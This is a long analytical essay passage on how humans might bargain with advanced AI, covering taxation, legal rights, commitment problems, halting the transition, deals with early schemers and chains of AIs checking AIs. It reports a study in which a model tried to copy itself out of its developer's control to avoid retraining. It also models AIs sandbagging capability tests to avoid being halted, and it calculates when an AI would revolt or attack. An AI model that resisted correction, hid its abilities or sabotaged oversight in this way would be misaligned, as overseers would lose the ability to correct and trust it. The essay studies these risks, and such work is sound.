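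Taxpayers who cannot leave would be better off than slaves, but they would still lack the say that an intermediate role requires. In Thompson's game, they make no choices. He suggests that the AI might limit itself, for instance by fixing its tax rates, because people who trusted those limits would produce more. But Olson argues that an absolute ruler's promises are never completely credible, because he can overrule any judge. Olson found no long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who respected their subjects' property and contracts. A superhuman AI might find a way to make a promise it could not break, but only if it wanted to.

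### An AI that can make its own zinc

Olson also explains that hunter-gatherers had little reason to keep slaves because captives could not produce enough beyond their own needs to justify the effort of guarding them. An AI might have just as little reason to keep humans as taxpayers if it could do their work itself.

Thompson argues that the worst outcome requires that humans can't punish the AI, that they can't leave, and that the AI is impatient. But a patient AI could also take everything if it no longer needed human output. Suppose it evicts people from their land and uses the same land and energy to mine zinc itself. Then *s* becomes what the AI's own mines yield after costs, instead of what it can take from discouraged humans. With the first theft still 10 and the tax still 4, the results are as follows.

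| AI's yield per period after eviction | Discount factor needed for it to keep taxing |
|---|---|
| 1 | at least 0.67 |
| 3 | at least 0.86 |
| 3.9 | at least 0.98 |
| 4 or more | none below 1 is enough |

The AI could gain by evicting the humans even if it mines less productively than they do. If the 10 units are what people produce in one period, they keep 6 after tax, so the AI gains by evicting them once its own mines would yield more than the 4 it collects. With a lighter tax, it would gain from eviction at an even lower yield.

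Past that point, the more patient the AI is, the more it would gain by evicting humans instead of taxing them, because it would give more weight to the extra zinc it could mine in later periods. If the AI's mines yield 5, eviction is worth 7 more than taxing when the discount factor is 0.5, and 15 more when it is 0.9.

Thompson answers this in a footnote, again by appealing to comparative advantage. Mining has an opportunity cost, because the AI could use the same computing power to design nanomachines. In the example, if the AI's mines yielded 10 but tied up computing power worth 8 elsewhere, it would gain only 2. It would then keep taxing as long as its discount factor was at least 0.75. But if computing became cheaper and the opportunity cost fell from 8 to 3, the gain would rise to 7, and the AI would evict the humans however patient it was. A mine probably does not need a superhuman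 mind to run it, so a much simpler system could do the work at little opportunity cost.

Land and energy have opportunity costs too. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence might get more of what it wants by using Earth's sunlight itself than by leaving it to humans and trading with them. Comparative advantage does not rule this out, just as Europeans did not necessarily gain more by trading with Native Americans than by taking their land. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, which Yudkowsky compares to $77 of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion. Arnault could easily spare $77, but he would not pay that for a cookie he could buy for less from someone else.

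Thompson's answer therefore holds as long as the AI's computing power is scarce and land and energy are plentiful. That may well be true for a while after AI surpasses humans, but it becomes less likely as the AI builds more computers. In Mohseni's terms, the AI's independence would also rise during that time.

Thompson does consider a self-sufficient AI in his conclusion. He thinks it would have little reason to steal from humans but might harm them in passing, for example by polluting. Following the economist Ronald Coase, he suggests that humans could pay it to stop, and that worse harm would give them more reason to find a way to pay. But an AI that does not need human goods may still want the land people live on. Those people might be willing to give almost anything to keep their land and still have nothing the AI wanted more.

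## Legal rights for both humans and AI

Thompson's taxpayers live under rules that their ruler makes and can change. Humans might be safer if they and the AI lived under the same law and could sue each other. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose that governments let advanced AIs make contracts, own property and sue anyone who wrongs them. They argue from human safety, not from the welfare of AI. Governments already give companies all three rights, for reasons other than sympathy.

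The proposal concerns AI of "moderate power". Such an AI is roughly at human level, has goals its makers did not intend, and can anticipate what others will do. It could either win or lose a fight with humanity.

### Why attack is each side's best reply

Under present law, an AI belongs to the company that made it. If the AI shares 40 per cent of the company's goals and a replacement would share 80 per cent, the company gains by switching the first one off or retraining it, and the police and courts will support the company. The AI cannot achieve its goals after that, so it has a reason to strike first against the company and everyone who would side with the company.

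Some experimental evidence suggests that AI systems resist such changes. Sekatskaya's *Against Coercion* (2026) cites a 2024 study of Claude 3 Opus, a language model made by Anthropic. In one setting, researchers told the model that retraining would give it new objectives, then gave it a chance to copy itself out of the company's control. It tried to do so 35 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent when it had not been told about the new objectives. Because the researchers arranged the opportunity, the result shows that a model can behave this way, but not how often one would outside such an experiment.

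Salib and Goldstein treat the situation between humans and AI as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side can attack or ignore the other. Attacking means trying to put the other side permanently out of action, which for humans includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. Ignoring means getting on with one's own goals. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but if both attack, both end up worse off than if neither had.

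| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI ignores | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by leaving them alone. If humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving them alone. Attacking is therefore better for the AI whatever it expects humans to do, and the same reasoning applies to humans. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have gotten 3,000 if neither had attacked.

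Only the order of the numbers matters. They reflect the assumptions that a winner takes what the loser would have used, that fighting destroys some of it, that striking is better than being struck, and that a war between two prepared sides destroys the most. The incentive to attack depends heavily on the first assumption. If a lone attacker could expect only 2,500, because cities and data centres would be destroyed, each side would rather leave a peaceful opponent alone. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games might fit, and choose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

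Threatening an AI with punishment would not deter it from breaking the law if it already expects humans to delete it, because it would have nothing more to lose.

### A bare right not to be harmed

A law could forbid people to delete an AI or change its goals without its consent, but still let its owner work it as hard as they liked. In Salib and Goldstein's figures, the payoffs would then be 1,500 for an AI that obeyed and 3,500 for humans. The AI would get only 1,000 by fighting, and humans only 3,000 by leaving it alone, so the AI would obey and humans would exploit it. This would produce an odd peace, because if humans stopped exploiting the AI, its best response would be to attack them and take 5,000.

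The peace is also fragile. Let *W* be what a lone attacker gets and *t* the amount that the right transfers from humans to the AI. The AI obeys only if *t* is more than 1,000, and humans prefer exploiting it to ignoring it only if *W* − *t* is more than 3,000. Both can be true only if

*W* > 4,000.

Any transfer between 1,000 and 2,000 keeps the peace when *W* is 5,000, but no transfer does when *W* is 3,999, even though the original game is still a prisoner's dilemma.

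Even where a suitable transfer exists, the AI may not expect it to last. The right takes from humans whatever it gives the AI, so humans always have a reason to repeal it. Most people say they oppose cruelty to animals, yet factory farming is legal and common, and shoppers will pay little to improve it. An AI that expected similar treatment would attack before humans repealed the right.

### How contracts turn one fight into repeated trade

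A contract in which humans and AI promised not to destroy each other would be worthless, because after a breach there would be no court left to hear the case. With smaller bargains, either side could sue if the other cheated. For example, AIs need computing power and humans own the computers, so an AI might design a vaccine in return for some hours in a data centre.

Without a court, even this exchange is a prisoner's dilemma. In Salib and Goldstein's example, each side gets 3 from an honest exchange and 1 if they don't trade. A buyer who takes the goods without paying gets 5 and leaves the seller with 0. If the seller can sue, cheating gets the buyer only 2, so the buyer does better by paying. The same applies to a seller who could keep both the money and the goods.

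A gain of 3 looks trivial beside the 5,000 from a successful attack. But an attack ends the game, whereas the two sides can trade again tomorrow. After 1,667 exchanges each has earned 5,001, and the choice has become this:

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI trades | AI 0, humans 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Once both have these rights, each side does best to trade if the other trades, but still does best to attack if the other attacks, so each has to be confident that the other means peace. Salib and Goldstein think humans could build that confidence by granting the rights early, while AIs are still weak enough to exploit. Giving up easy profits would show that humans were serious.

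An AI's right to make contracts depends on its rights to own property and to sue for damages. If an AI could not own property, anyone could take what it earned. Portugal's Inquisition singled out rich merchants of Jewish descent because it could confiscate their wealth, and foreign merchants then became reluctant to trade with the Portuguese at all. If people could damage an AI without paying for it, they could use threats to force it into agreements.

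The model makes trade look safer than it is because it leaves out impatience. Salib and Goldstein say that impatience would generally just mean more rounds of trade, but extra rounds can make up for it only up to a point. With the discount factor δ from Thompson's model, endless trade at 3 a round is worth 3/(1 − δ), which reaches the 5,000 needed to deter an attack only if δ is at least 0.9994. To be that patient, an AI must value a gain one year away at 80 per cent or more of the same gain now if a round lasts a day, or 99.3 per cent or more if a round lasts a month. A less patient AI would attack however many rounds lay ahead, unless the gains from trade grew quickly.

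The model also gives an attacker a total of 5,000 no matter when it attacks, which implies that an AI that attacked humans after years of trade would lose everything it had earned. An AI that kept its earnings would compare the gains from attacking only with the gains from future trade, so past trade would not deter it if humans were about to run out of things to sell.

Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade prevents violence between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded have seen less religious conflict. In a randomised trial, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. The economist Saumitra Jha, who studied the Indian cities, thinks trade kept the peace because Muslim merchants had overseas connections that their Hindu neighbours could neither copy nor seize. His explanation supports the model,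 but it also shows how much peace depends on humans keeping something that AI cannot copy.

### An AI that needs nothing and risks nothing

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their argument does not cover a "high-power" AI, which could defeat humanity reliably and with little effort, and might need nothing from it. If such AIs came first, they write, humans would be "dead either way", with or without AI rights. Trade in land or computers alone would also protect people only until these had been sold, so in the long run human work must stay valuable to AI. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage to keep it valuable but accept, as Smith does, that this fails if energy is what limits AI.

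They think an AI would have to be extraordinarily strong to reach this point, because even one with no use for human work might fear a war. In their example, a war destroys a fifth of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can then expect 40 per cent of the original resources from fighting, so both would accept any peaceful division that gives them more. If the AI instead had a 99 per cent chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1 per cent of resources, it could expect about 98 per cent from fighting. If fear of war were its only reason to keep the peace, it would leave humans at most about 2 per cent.

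Humans could improve these odds by making war more destructive. Salib and Goldstein suggest a "dead hand" that would wreck the production of advanced chips if an AI seized power. If it destroyed 30 per cent of what the AI wanted, the AI could expect only about 69 per cent from the same war, and humans might keep up to 31 per cent. But an AI able to win so easily might also find and disable the dead hand first.

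Rights could make the danger worse if an AI used its earnings to grow from moderate to high power. Salib and Goldstein reply that without rights, humans and AIs would go to war straight away, so rights at worst postpone the war. They recognise that the delay would leave humans worse off if they would have won the early war but will lose the later one. They would therefore deny AIs any right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private. An AI with property could also be fined, and they would base the fine on how much power it might have gained from the offence, even if nobody had yet been harmed.

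### Living from property

Robin Hanson made a broader case for law in *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 blog post. He asked what people would look for if they had to move to another country. He argued that they would want neighbours who could use their skills, sold good things cheaply and did not rob them. They would hardly choose a country by how its inhabitants answered surveys about their values. Neighbours who shared their tastes might even be a nuisance, because they would crowd the same hiking trails.

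Hanson thought that people choosing what kind of machines to live with should reason in the same way. While machines are not much more capable than humans, humans should want them to be able and law-abiding. Once machines are vastly more capable, humans will be like retirees choosing where to live, with few skills to sell and mainly needing the locals to respect their property. If the machines kept the peace with humans through the same law they used among themselves, humans could live well on what they owned, however strange the machines' goals were.

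This applies more widely than Salib and Goldstein's model, because retirees do not have to be useful. But most retirees who move abroad can leave again, and their own government may object if someone robs them. Neither would be true of humans on a planet run by AI.

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, argued in *Consider Granting AIs Freedom* (2024) that if people treat AIs with their own goals as property, those AIs will have no lawful way to pursue their goals and a strong incentive to deceive or resist their owners. Freedom would give them a peaceful alternative and something to lose by breaking the law. He also thinks some AIs may matter morally, in which case owning them could be wrong in itself.

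Barnett's proposal is a problem for anyone who expects humans to live on their investments, because a free AI keeps its own wages. Humans could still own land, power stations, computers and shares, but they would no longer own the AIs, the most productive workers in the economy.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge doubts that owning capital would be enough in any case. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2025), he compares humans to the aristocrats who owned most of Europe's land and nearly all its wealth before the Industrial Revolution. The new fortunes went to the people who built and ran the factories, and political power followed. If humans merely owned capital while AIs founded and managed every company, new wealth and then political power would probably go to the AIs.

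The comparison is a good one, but it supports Millidge only in part, because a group can be overtaken without having its property taken. From the 1870s, cheap American grain cut the rents of British landowners. Parliament imposed a new tax on their estates in 1894, and the House of Lords lost most of its power to block laws in 1911. Yet many of these families stayed comfortable, and a few are still among the richest in the country. In Russia, by contrast, the Bolsheviks abolished landowners' ownership of land without compensation in 1917.

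Britain's industrialists owned property and needed courts to protect it, while the Bolsheviks wanted to abolish private property in land. Humans do not need to remain dominant to have a lasting place, so an outcome like that of the British landowners would count as a success. Whether humans could expect that outcome depends on what the rising AIs wanted from the law.

### Who would enforce the law

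Salib and Goldstein concede that neither humans nor AIs can credibly promise not to capture or destroy the courts. In their model, the courts survive because both sides expect to gain more from trade than from conquest. Law helps the two sides reach a peaceful outcome and trust each other to keep to it, but it cannot stop an AI that would gain by breaking the peace.

Sekatskaya argues that forcing AI to obey can work only if humans permanently keep an advantage in knowledge and physical power, which they cannot do against faster and cleverer systems. She would replace control with a "Synthetic Social Contract", under which humans and AIs cooperate as rational agents because both benefit. Her proposal faces a similar difficulty. If she is right about control, humans could not force an AI to keep the contract either, so it would last only as long as the AI benefited from it.

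The usual legal penalties may fail against AIs. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, considers fining, suspending or deleting AIs that break the law. Companies may not want to build such penalties into products that earn them money, and humans may be unable to switch off an AI more capable than they are. Nobody knows whether these penalties would deter such an AI, since its motives may differ greatly from those of people and firms.

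AIs are also starting to help make the law. Kolt notes that a Brazilian city used AI to draft legislation in 2023, and that some American federal judges have used it for research and drafting. Several of Anthropic's Claude models helped write the document that guides Claude's behaviour. In each case humans still approved the result. But an AI with more freedom could relax the rules that apply to it, as companies have often done by lobbying. Kolt warns that granting AIs broad rights might speed this up.

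Humans could then lose their property without anyone openly breaking the law. AI lawmakers might change rules faster than people could learn them, or write judgments that no human could understand. They might require property owners to guard against more risks than any human could keep track of. Every human owner would be negligent, and a court that followed property law exactly could award their houses to the AIs that sued them.

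One remedy Kolt considers comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who thought that a legal system works well when people treat its rules as standards for their own conduct and not just as warnings of punishment. An AI with this attitude would obey the law even when nobody could force it to. Kolt regards building such an AI as an open problem, since a system that only behaves well in tests would look the same. The remedy also narrows the gap between law and values that Hanson relied on, because respect for the law is itself a value that someone would have to instil.

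Mohseni objects that with binding institutions, the question becomes whether the enforcer cares. This objection is strong if AIs run the courts and the police, because humans are then safe only if those AIs care about humans, care about the law, or find the law useful themselves.

### A law that AIs need among themselves

Hanson's answer, probably the strongest available, is that AIs would have a use for the law. AIs with different goals and similar strength would need a way to settle disputes over land, energy and computers without fighting. If the same law also protected humans, robbing humans would endanger it, just as robbing retirees would endanger the law among Hanson's ems. Whoever enforced the law would not need to care about humans.

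This protection could be stronger if humans were poor. Suppose that humans own 1 per cent of all wealth and AIs own the rest, and that a breakdown of the law would cost the AIs half of what they own. By robbing humans, the AIs would gain 1 percentage point and risk 49.5, so robbery would be worthwhile only if the chance of a breakdown were below about 2 per cent. If humans owned 20 per cent, the AIs would gain 20 points and risk 40, so robbery would be worthwhile at any chance below 50 per cent. But if robbing humans did not endanger the law among AIs, even the smallest human holding would be worth taking.

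The argument works only if there are several AIs that cannot easily combine. Salib and Goldstein themselves suggest that when the first human-level AI appears, millions of copies with identical goals might act as a single decision-maker. Courts would then have no disputes between those copies to settle. Kolt expects most AI agents to be built on a handful of underlying models, which would also make their decisions less independent, however many agents there are.

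It also depends on the AIs being unable to separate human property from their own. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), the United States Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. The Cherokee had a written constitution, courts and a newspaper. Georgia ignored the ruling and gave Cherokee land to settlers by lottery, and in 1838 soldiers drove most of the Cherokee west. The settlers kept suing one another over boundaries and debts. They could rob the Cherokee without endangering their own titles because everyone knew whose property rights were being ignored.

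AIs could draw such a line easily, since human bodies and data centres are easy to tell apart. It would be harder if humans and AIs owned shares in the same companies, or if emulations and augmented people blurred the difference between them. Salib and Goldstein's precautions therefore work against the protection that Hanson describes. A law that denies AIs privacy, free copying and self-improvement may be necessary while humans are the stronger party, but it has to define who is human. A court run by AIs could later use the same definition against humans.

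## A bargain made while AI is still at human level

Salib and Goldstein want governments to grant AIs rights while AIs are still weak enough to exploit, and timing matters for other bargains too. A human-level AI may need human workers, power stations and chip factories, and it might lose a fight, so it could well accept terms that leave humans a large share. A superhuman AI that needed nothing from humans and risked little by fighting them would have no obvious reason to keep those terms. Humans would therefore want to make a lasting agreement early, but it is hard to enforce an agreement against a party that is about to become much stronger.

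### Promises that a rising power cannot make

The political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why states fight when war destroys things they could have divided. One of his answers is the commitment problem. A party that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms, because it will later be able to demand better ones. Its rival knows this and may prefer to fight now.

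Suppose humans and an AI divide 100 units of resources a year for ten years. A war would destroy a fifth of the remaining resources and give the winner all the rest. Humans have a 60 per cent chance of winning this year, but only 10 per cent from next year on. Fighting now is worth 0.6 × 800 = 480 units to them. If they keep the peace, they can get at most 100 units this year, and after that the AI need offer only the 8 units a year that they could expect from fighting. Peace is therefore worth at most 172 units to them, so they attack. Both sides would do better with an even split for all ten years, which would give each 500 units, than with war, which gives humans 480 on average and the AI 320. The AI would gladly promise the even split, but humans have no reason to believe it would keep that promise once it was stronger.

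Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies this reasoning to AI with roughly human-level power. His example is Israel, which bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to keep Iraq from becoming a stronger enemy. He also cites later work by Fearon, who found that rivals may be able to avoid war if power shifts gradually. In the example above, if the humans' chance of winning fell by only five points a year, the AI could keep the peace by paying them 84 units this year, because they could still fight next year on nearly as good terms. But the payment would shrink every year, to 12 units by the tenth, so a gradual shift can prevent a war without giving humans a lasting place.

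Goldstein expects sudden shifts in power, because new abilities sometimes appear abruptly as developers train larger models, and because AI may speed up its own improvement. Some of the likely disputes would also be about power. An AI would lose power by accepting an off switch, as humans would by letting it improve itself. Even a compromise that allowed a little self-improvement would shift some power to the AI.

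The other main cause of war, according to Goldstein, is poor information. Two sides that agree on their chances have room for a deal, because peace saves what a war would destroy. But if each believes it has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war that destroys a fifth of the resources, each expects to get 56 per cent of the original resources by fighting, and no division can satisfy both. The chances are hard to estimate because test scores are a poor guide to who would win, there has never been a war between humans and AI, and biological weapons may not harm software. Uncertainty alone would not make the two sides disagree, but Goldstein thinks they may interpret the same evidence differently and both would gain by bluffing. People who regard AI as a docile tool may not believe it could win at all.

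He also worries that a war would be hard to limit. Armies sometimes spare enemy cities for fear of losing their own, but an AI may have no civilians, and its data centres may stand inside human cities. He suggests measuring AI's abilities better, limiting how fast they grow, and perhaps giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica, so that they too would have borders to defend. Limiting growth deals most directly with the commitment problem, but it requires humans to hold back the technology, the choice that Mohseni models.

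### When humans would halt the transition

One version of Mohseni's model has two periods. After the first, humans can halt the transition to more capable, independent AI and keep the terms they already have. If they don't halt it, they bargain again with the AI that results.

This example uses Mohseni's illustrative values and assumes an AI that does not care about humans and needs no human help by the second period. In the first period, the AI can do only a fifth of its work alone and has little bargaining power, so Nash's formula gives humans about 62 per cent of the resources. In the second period, the AI is 50 times as productive, and humans would lose four-fifths of their pre-AI welfare if bargaining failed. Resources are now more productive in human hands too, so a fifth of them would leave people slightly better off than 62 per cent did before.

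| Choice after the first period | Human welfare | AI's output |
|---|---|---|
| Halt and keep the first terms | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Continue without a binding promise | 0.13 | 100 |
| Continue with a binding promise of a fifth | 0.86 | 80 |

Humans halt because they would lose most of their welfare if they continued without a promise. The AI loses nearly all its potential output, and humans miss a small gain. Mohseni proves that if the AI could bind itself in advance, humans would halt only when no later division could make one side better off than halting without making the other worse off. He also proves that if humans would halt at one level of AI independence and bargaining power, they would halt at any higher level where the two sides could still reach an agreement.

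A moderately caring AI can make matters worse. Mohseni computed outcomes for a range of second-period cases that differ in the AI's independence and bargaining power. When the AI gave human welfare no weight, humans halted at a loss to both sides in 65 per cent of the cases. This rose to 86 per cent at a weight of 0.8 and fell to zero at weights of at least 0.998. The exact percentages depend on his choice of cases. The rise occurs because a moderately caring AI offers excellent terms at first, so humans have more to lose by going on, but its care is too weak to protect them once it is vastly more productive.

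A device that bound the AI to its commitments could solve the problem, but it would have to keep working on an AI that may later become smarter than whoever enforces it. Mohseni recommends building it while humans still have leverage, because they would have to bargain over its terms. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives another reason to act early, which is that some deals benefit both sides only while neither knows how things will turn out. Two parties with equal chances of winning might each promise the loser a tenth of everything, as insurance. Once they know who has won, the winner has no reason to sign. The drawback of acting early is that people would make lasting commitments before they had much time to think.

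Mohseni assumes that humans act as one and can halt AI whenever they choose. But companies and governments compete, and a company that stops alone may lose its place to a rival. If humans cannot halt AI together, threatening to do so will not persuade it to promise them anything.

### AIs that hide what they can do

Humans also have to know when to halt, which gives AI a reason to hide its abilities. In another of Mohseni's results, an AI takes a test of how capable it is. Humans would halt any AI that they knew to be highly capable, because they cannot tell which of the capable ones are dangerous. Let *V* be what the AI gains if humans let it continue, η (eta) the chance that the test exposes an AI that is hiding its ability, and ζ (zeta) what hiding costs it. A capable AI hides its ability if

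ζ < (1 − η)*V*.

If the AI gains 10 by continuing and loses 3 by hiding, it will hide from a test that catches 60 per cent of those that try, because its expected gain of 4 is more than the loss. It will not hide from a test that catches 75 per cent, because the expected gain falls to 2.5.

An AI that cares about humans hides its ability for the same reason, and has another reason to do so if letting it continue would benefit people. Humans therefore can't infer an AI's goals from catching it hiding its ability. The result also requires capable AIs to be fairly rare. Suppose a weak AI brings humans a gain of 1 and a capable one an average loss of 9. With the test that catches 60 per cent of capable AIs, humans can let every low scorer continue without an expected loss only if no more than about 22 per cent of AIs are capable.

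Mohseni notes that researchers have already made language models deliberately underperform on tests of this kind. He advises against basing a halt on capability alone, since that gives every capable AI a motive to hide its capability. But the AIs he considers care only about results. An AI that refused to deceive people whatever the consequences would reveal its ability even if it expected them to halt it, though people would still need some way to recognise such an AI.

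### What humans could offer an early AI

Humans could also try to make cooperation more attractive than revolt. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that an AI's choice depends on how it values cooperating, revolting successfully, and revolting and failing. Call these values *C*, *W* and *F*. An AI that maximises expected value revolts if its chance of success is greater than

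(*C* − *F*)/(*W* − *F*).

Suppose a successful revolt is worth 100 to an AI and a failed one is worth 0, and humans offer it a hundredth of all resources not to revolt. If that share is worth 1 to the AI, it revolts as soon as its chance of success passes 1 per cent. An AI with wants so modest that the same share is worth 90 waits until its chance passes 90 per cent.

Shulman suggests that if nobody can make AI reliably safe, developers might at least build systems whose wants are easy to satisfy. They could also make credible promises that narrow the gap between what an AI gets by cooperating and what it would get by winning a revolt. As the AI's chance of winning grows, a fixed offer soon stops working on one that always wants more, but a modest AI would keep the bargain for much longer. Even so, a superhuman AI with a 99 per cent chance of winning would revolt in this example unless humans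 could offer it nearly everything it wanted.

*Making deals with early schemers* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes bargaining with schemers, AIs that pursue their own goals while pretending to cooperate, before they become powerful. A schemer counts as early if it has less than a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control of the future, either directly or through a successor. Redwood guesses that this stage ends roughly when AI can do all the work of AI research and development.

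In Redwood's fictional example, a company's model secretly sabotages safety research in March 2028 because the research might expose its goals. The model never tries to take over, but a more capable one that the company deploys that December eventually does. Redwood thinks a deal with the first model could have prevented this.

The company would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI, which cannot sign a contract itself. Some of the money might go immediately to a cause the AI favoured, or buy computing time for the AI to work out what it values. The foundation would invest most of the money until humans had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept the agreement. In return, the AI would demonstrate how it deceives people, stop its sabotage, report security holes and reveal any signals it uses to collude with other AIs.

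An early AI has few good alternatives to a bargain. A newer model will soon replace it, perhaps with quite different goals. To give that model its own goals, the early AI would have to interfere secretly with the training, even though the company, working openly, has already failed at a similar task. It also cannot negotiate with a model that does not yet exist. Redwood compares the early AI to someone in a besieged city who considers opening the gates in the hope that the conquerors will be grateful, which has worked out well for some traitors and badly for others.

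Even an AI that wants as much as possible might therefore accept. A promised 1 per cent of all resources is worth more to it than a 0.5 per cent chance of getting everything, provided it thinks humans are more than 50 per cent likely to pay. It has some reason to doubt that they will, because developers test models in invented situations and sometimes train them on false documents, so the offer could be another test. Redwood suggests paying small debts promptly to build a track record. Companies could also reserve a signal that only they can produce and never lie in messages that carry it.

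*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends starting with deals that both sides can verifiably complete soon. Such deals don't require long-term trust, but this approach would rule out many of Redwood's larger payments, which have to wait until humans can check what the AI did.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Making deals with early schemers* says that an AI's bare admission of scheming would not convince sceptics, so the commenter would pay more for strong evidence. A reader of Redwood Research's blog worries that an early AI might exaggerate the danger from its successor to get better terms. Both problems are serious, but a company could pay for things it can check, such as a reported security hole.

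Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* points out that making a deal usually means treating the other side as a creature with wants. But as in Mohseni's model, the AI only needs to behave as if it had wants. If an offer reliably changed what the AI did, the deal would work whether or not the AI felt anything. But the offer might change only what the AI says. Redwood acknowledges that a model might agree to a deal in one conversation and fail to keep it in others, and suggests training the model on documents about the agreement so that it remembers.

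Humans can bargain with an early AI for its help, which might let them delay its successor or build a safer one, but the early AI cannot guarantee that the successor will respect the terms.

### Whether an AI would fear its successor

An AI that is about to build a more capable one faces the same gorilla problem that humans do. Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that this would make many AIs reluctant to build stronger ones. For example, if an AI built to make paperclips creates a stronger AI to collect steel, the stronger one may start dismantling the hardware its maker runs on, and the maker may be unable to stop it.

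Copying its goal into the new AI might not help. If the original AI values only the paperclips it makes itself, the new one may value only those that it makes, and the two will compete for steel. The original could rewrite its own code instead of building a separate AI, but its goals might drift in the process. Someone suggested that it could then change back, but Salib replied on the Alignment Forum that the altered AI would want to preserve its new goals.

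Salib thinks the outcome depends on the order in which an AI becomes able to improve itself, recognise the danger, and pass its own goals on to a stronger AI. An AI that can recognise the danger before it can control a successor's goals has reason to wait. Humans recognised the danger without knowing how to control a stronger AI's goals, so he expects human-level AIs to do the same. He predicts that progress will level off for a while near human level, at least if the decision is left to AIs. He also argues, from work in algorithmic game theory, that AIs could agree to avoid a race more easily than humans can.

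If he is right, Mohseni's example changes a good deal. Mohseni treats the AI before and after the transition as one party, which gains enormously by continuing. For an AI whose successor had different goals, the payoff from continuing in the table above would fall from 100 to perhaps zero, and the AI would prefer the 0.76 it gets if humans halt. It would also have less reason to hide its capability, because a halt would protect it too.

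*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* takes the opposite view. According to *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page in the book's online supplement, AIs that can improve themselves probably will, since greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. Salib can reply that it helps only if the goal survives the improvement. But some improvements pose little risk to the goal. An AI that moved to faster chips, for example, would keep the same goals but, like one of Hanson's emulations, would be much harder to bargain with. And an AI that cared about the total number of paperclips, whoever made them, would not object to being replaced by a better maker.

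The larger difficulty is that AI companies, not the AIs, currently decide whether to build the next model. Many company leaders say they recognise the danger but carry on, partly because their rivals will. If an AI refused to help, the company might retrain it or give the work to a model that would do it. Secret sabotage might delay the successor longer, but it would make the AI a poor ally, because humans could not tell which of its results to trust.

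Humans and a human-level AI might both want to delay a successor until somebody knew how to control its goals, and both could work on that problem in the meantime. But they would disagree about whose goals the successor should have. Their alliance would therefore be strongest while the problem remained unsolved, and each side would have to worry that the other might solve it first and keep the solution secret. A promise to preserve the AI and pay it later, similar to Redwood's, might give it enough of a stake in a human-controlled future to share what it found.

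### How long the human-level stage might last

A bargain of this kind would take time. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took about three years to negotiate and nearly two more to come into force, even though everyone involved already knew how to make treaties.

The time available depends largely on whether AI speeds up the development of its successors. Suppose the next doubling of capability takes a year, and each later one takes 70 per cent as long as the one before. Ten doublings would then take about 39 months, with the last taking about two weeks. If every doubling took a year, the same progress would take ten years, or longer if the difficulty of finding new ideas grew faster than AI's ability to find them.

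Nobody knows which of these is closest. In Redwood Research's story, only nine months pass between a model that automates software engineering and one that can do all of AI research and development, but that figure is an illustration, not a measurement. AI could also take over a large share of the research before speeding it up much. If it did a quarter of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only a third faster. Research would speed up steeply only as the last human tasks disappeared, so most of the acceleration might come late and with little warning.

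People could also try to prolong the human-level stage. Goldstein suggests limiting how far AI systems can improve other AI systems, which would weaken the feedback that makes each doubling quicker than the last. Such a limit would face the same difficulty as a halt, because a company that ignored it could pull ahead of the rest.

People might still be able to bargain after AI passes human level. A superhuman AI may still need them to build power stations and repair chip factories until robots can do the work, and building enough robots could take years. But people can lose much of their bargaining power before they stop being useful, as they do in Mohseni's illustration of an AI that gradually becomes independent.

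## A chain of AIs in which each checks the next

Humans who saw that they were losing their bargaining power might try to keep authority by having AIs they trust check AIs they cannot understand. In *Chaining God*, the mathematician Stuart Armstrong (2008) summarised such a plan, which he had written up the year before. Humans would first build an AI simple enough for them to understand. Once they trusted it, it would check a slightly more capable second AI, the second would check a third, and so on up to an AI far beyond human comprehension. Humans would then rank lowest in capability, but the AIs would still take their orders.

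### Armstrong's proposal

Each step has to be small because an AI can vouch only for a successor it understands. LessWrong's *AGI Chaining* describes a version in which each AI improves only a copy of itself, so the original remains to examine the result. A large jump anywhere in the chain would again leave a weaker mind guessing about a much stronger one, which is the problem Armstrong wanted to avoid.

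Armstrong thinks humans could guide a supremely intelligent machine, though he admits the idea seems ridiculous. He argues that people are hopeless at predicting what a moral system would lead to but good at judging the consequences once someone has worked them out. The top AI would therefore predict the consequences for humans to judge. In a seminar abstract, he described this as reducing the hard problem of making an AI friendly to the somewhat easier problem of trusting one.

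Trust may not be much easier. An AI can be honest with humans and still be wrong about its successor, so every AI in the chain needs good judgement as well as good intentions. People also judge consequences less reliably when the AI chooses which ones to describe and how.

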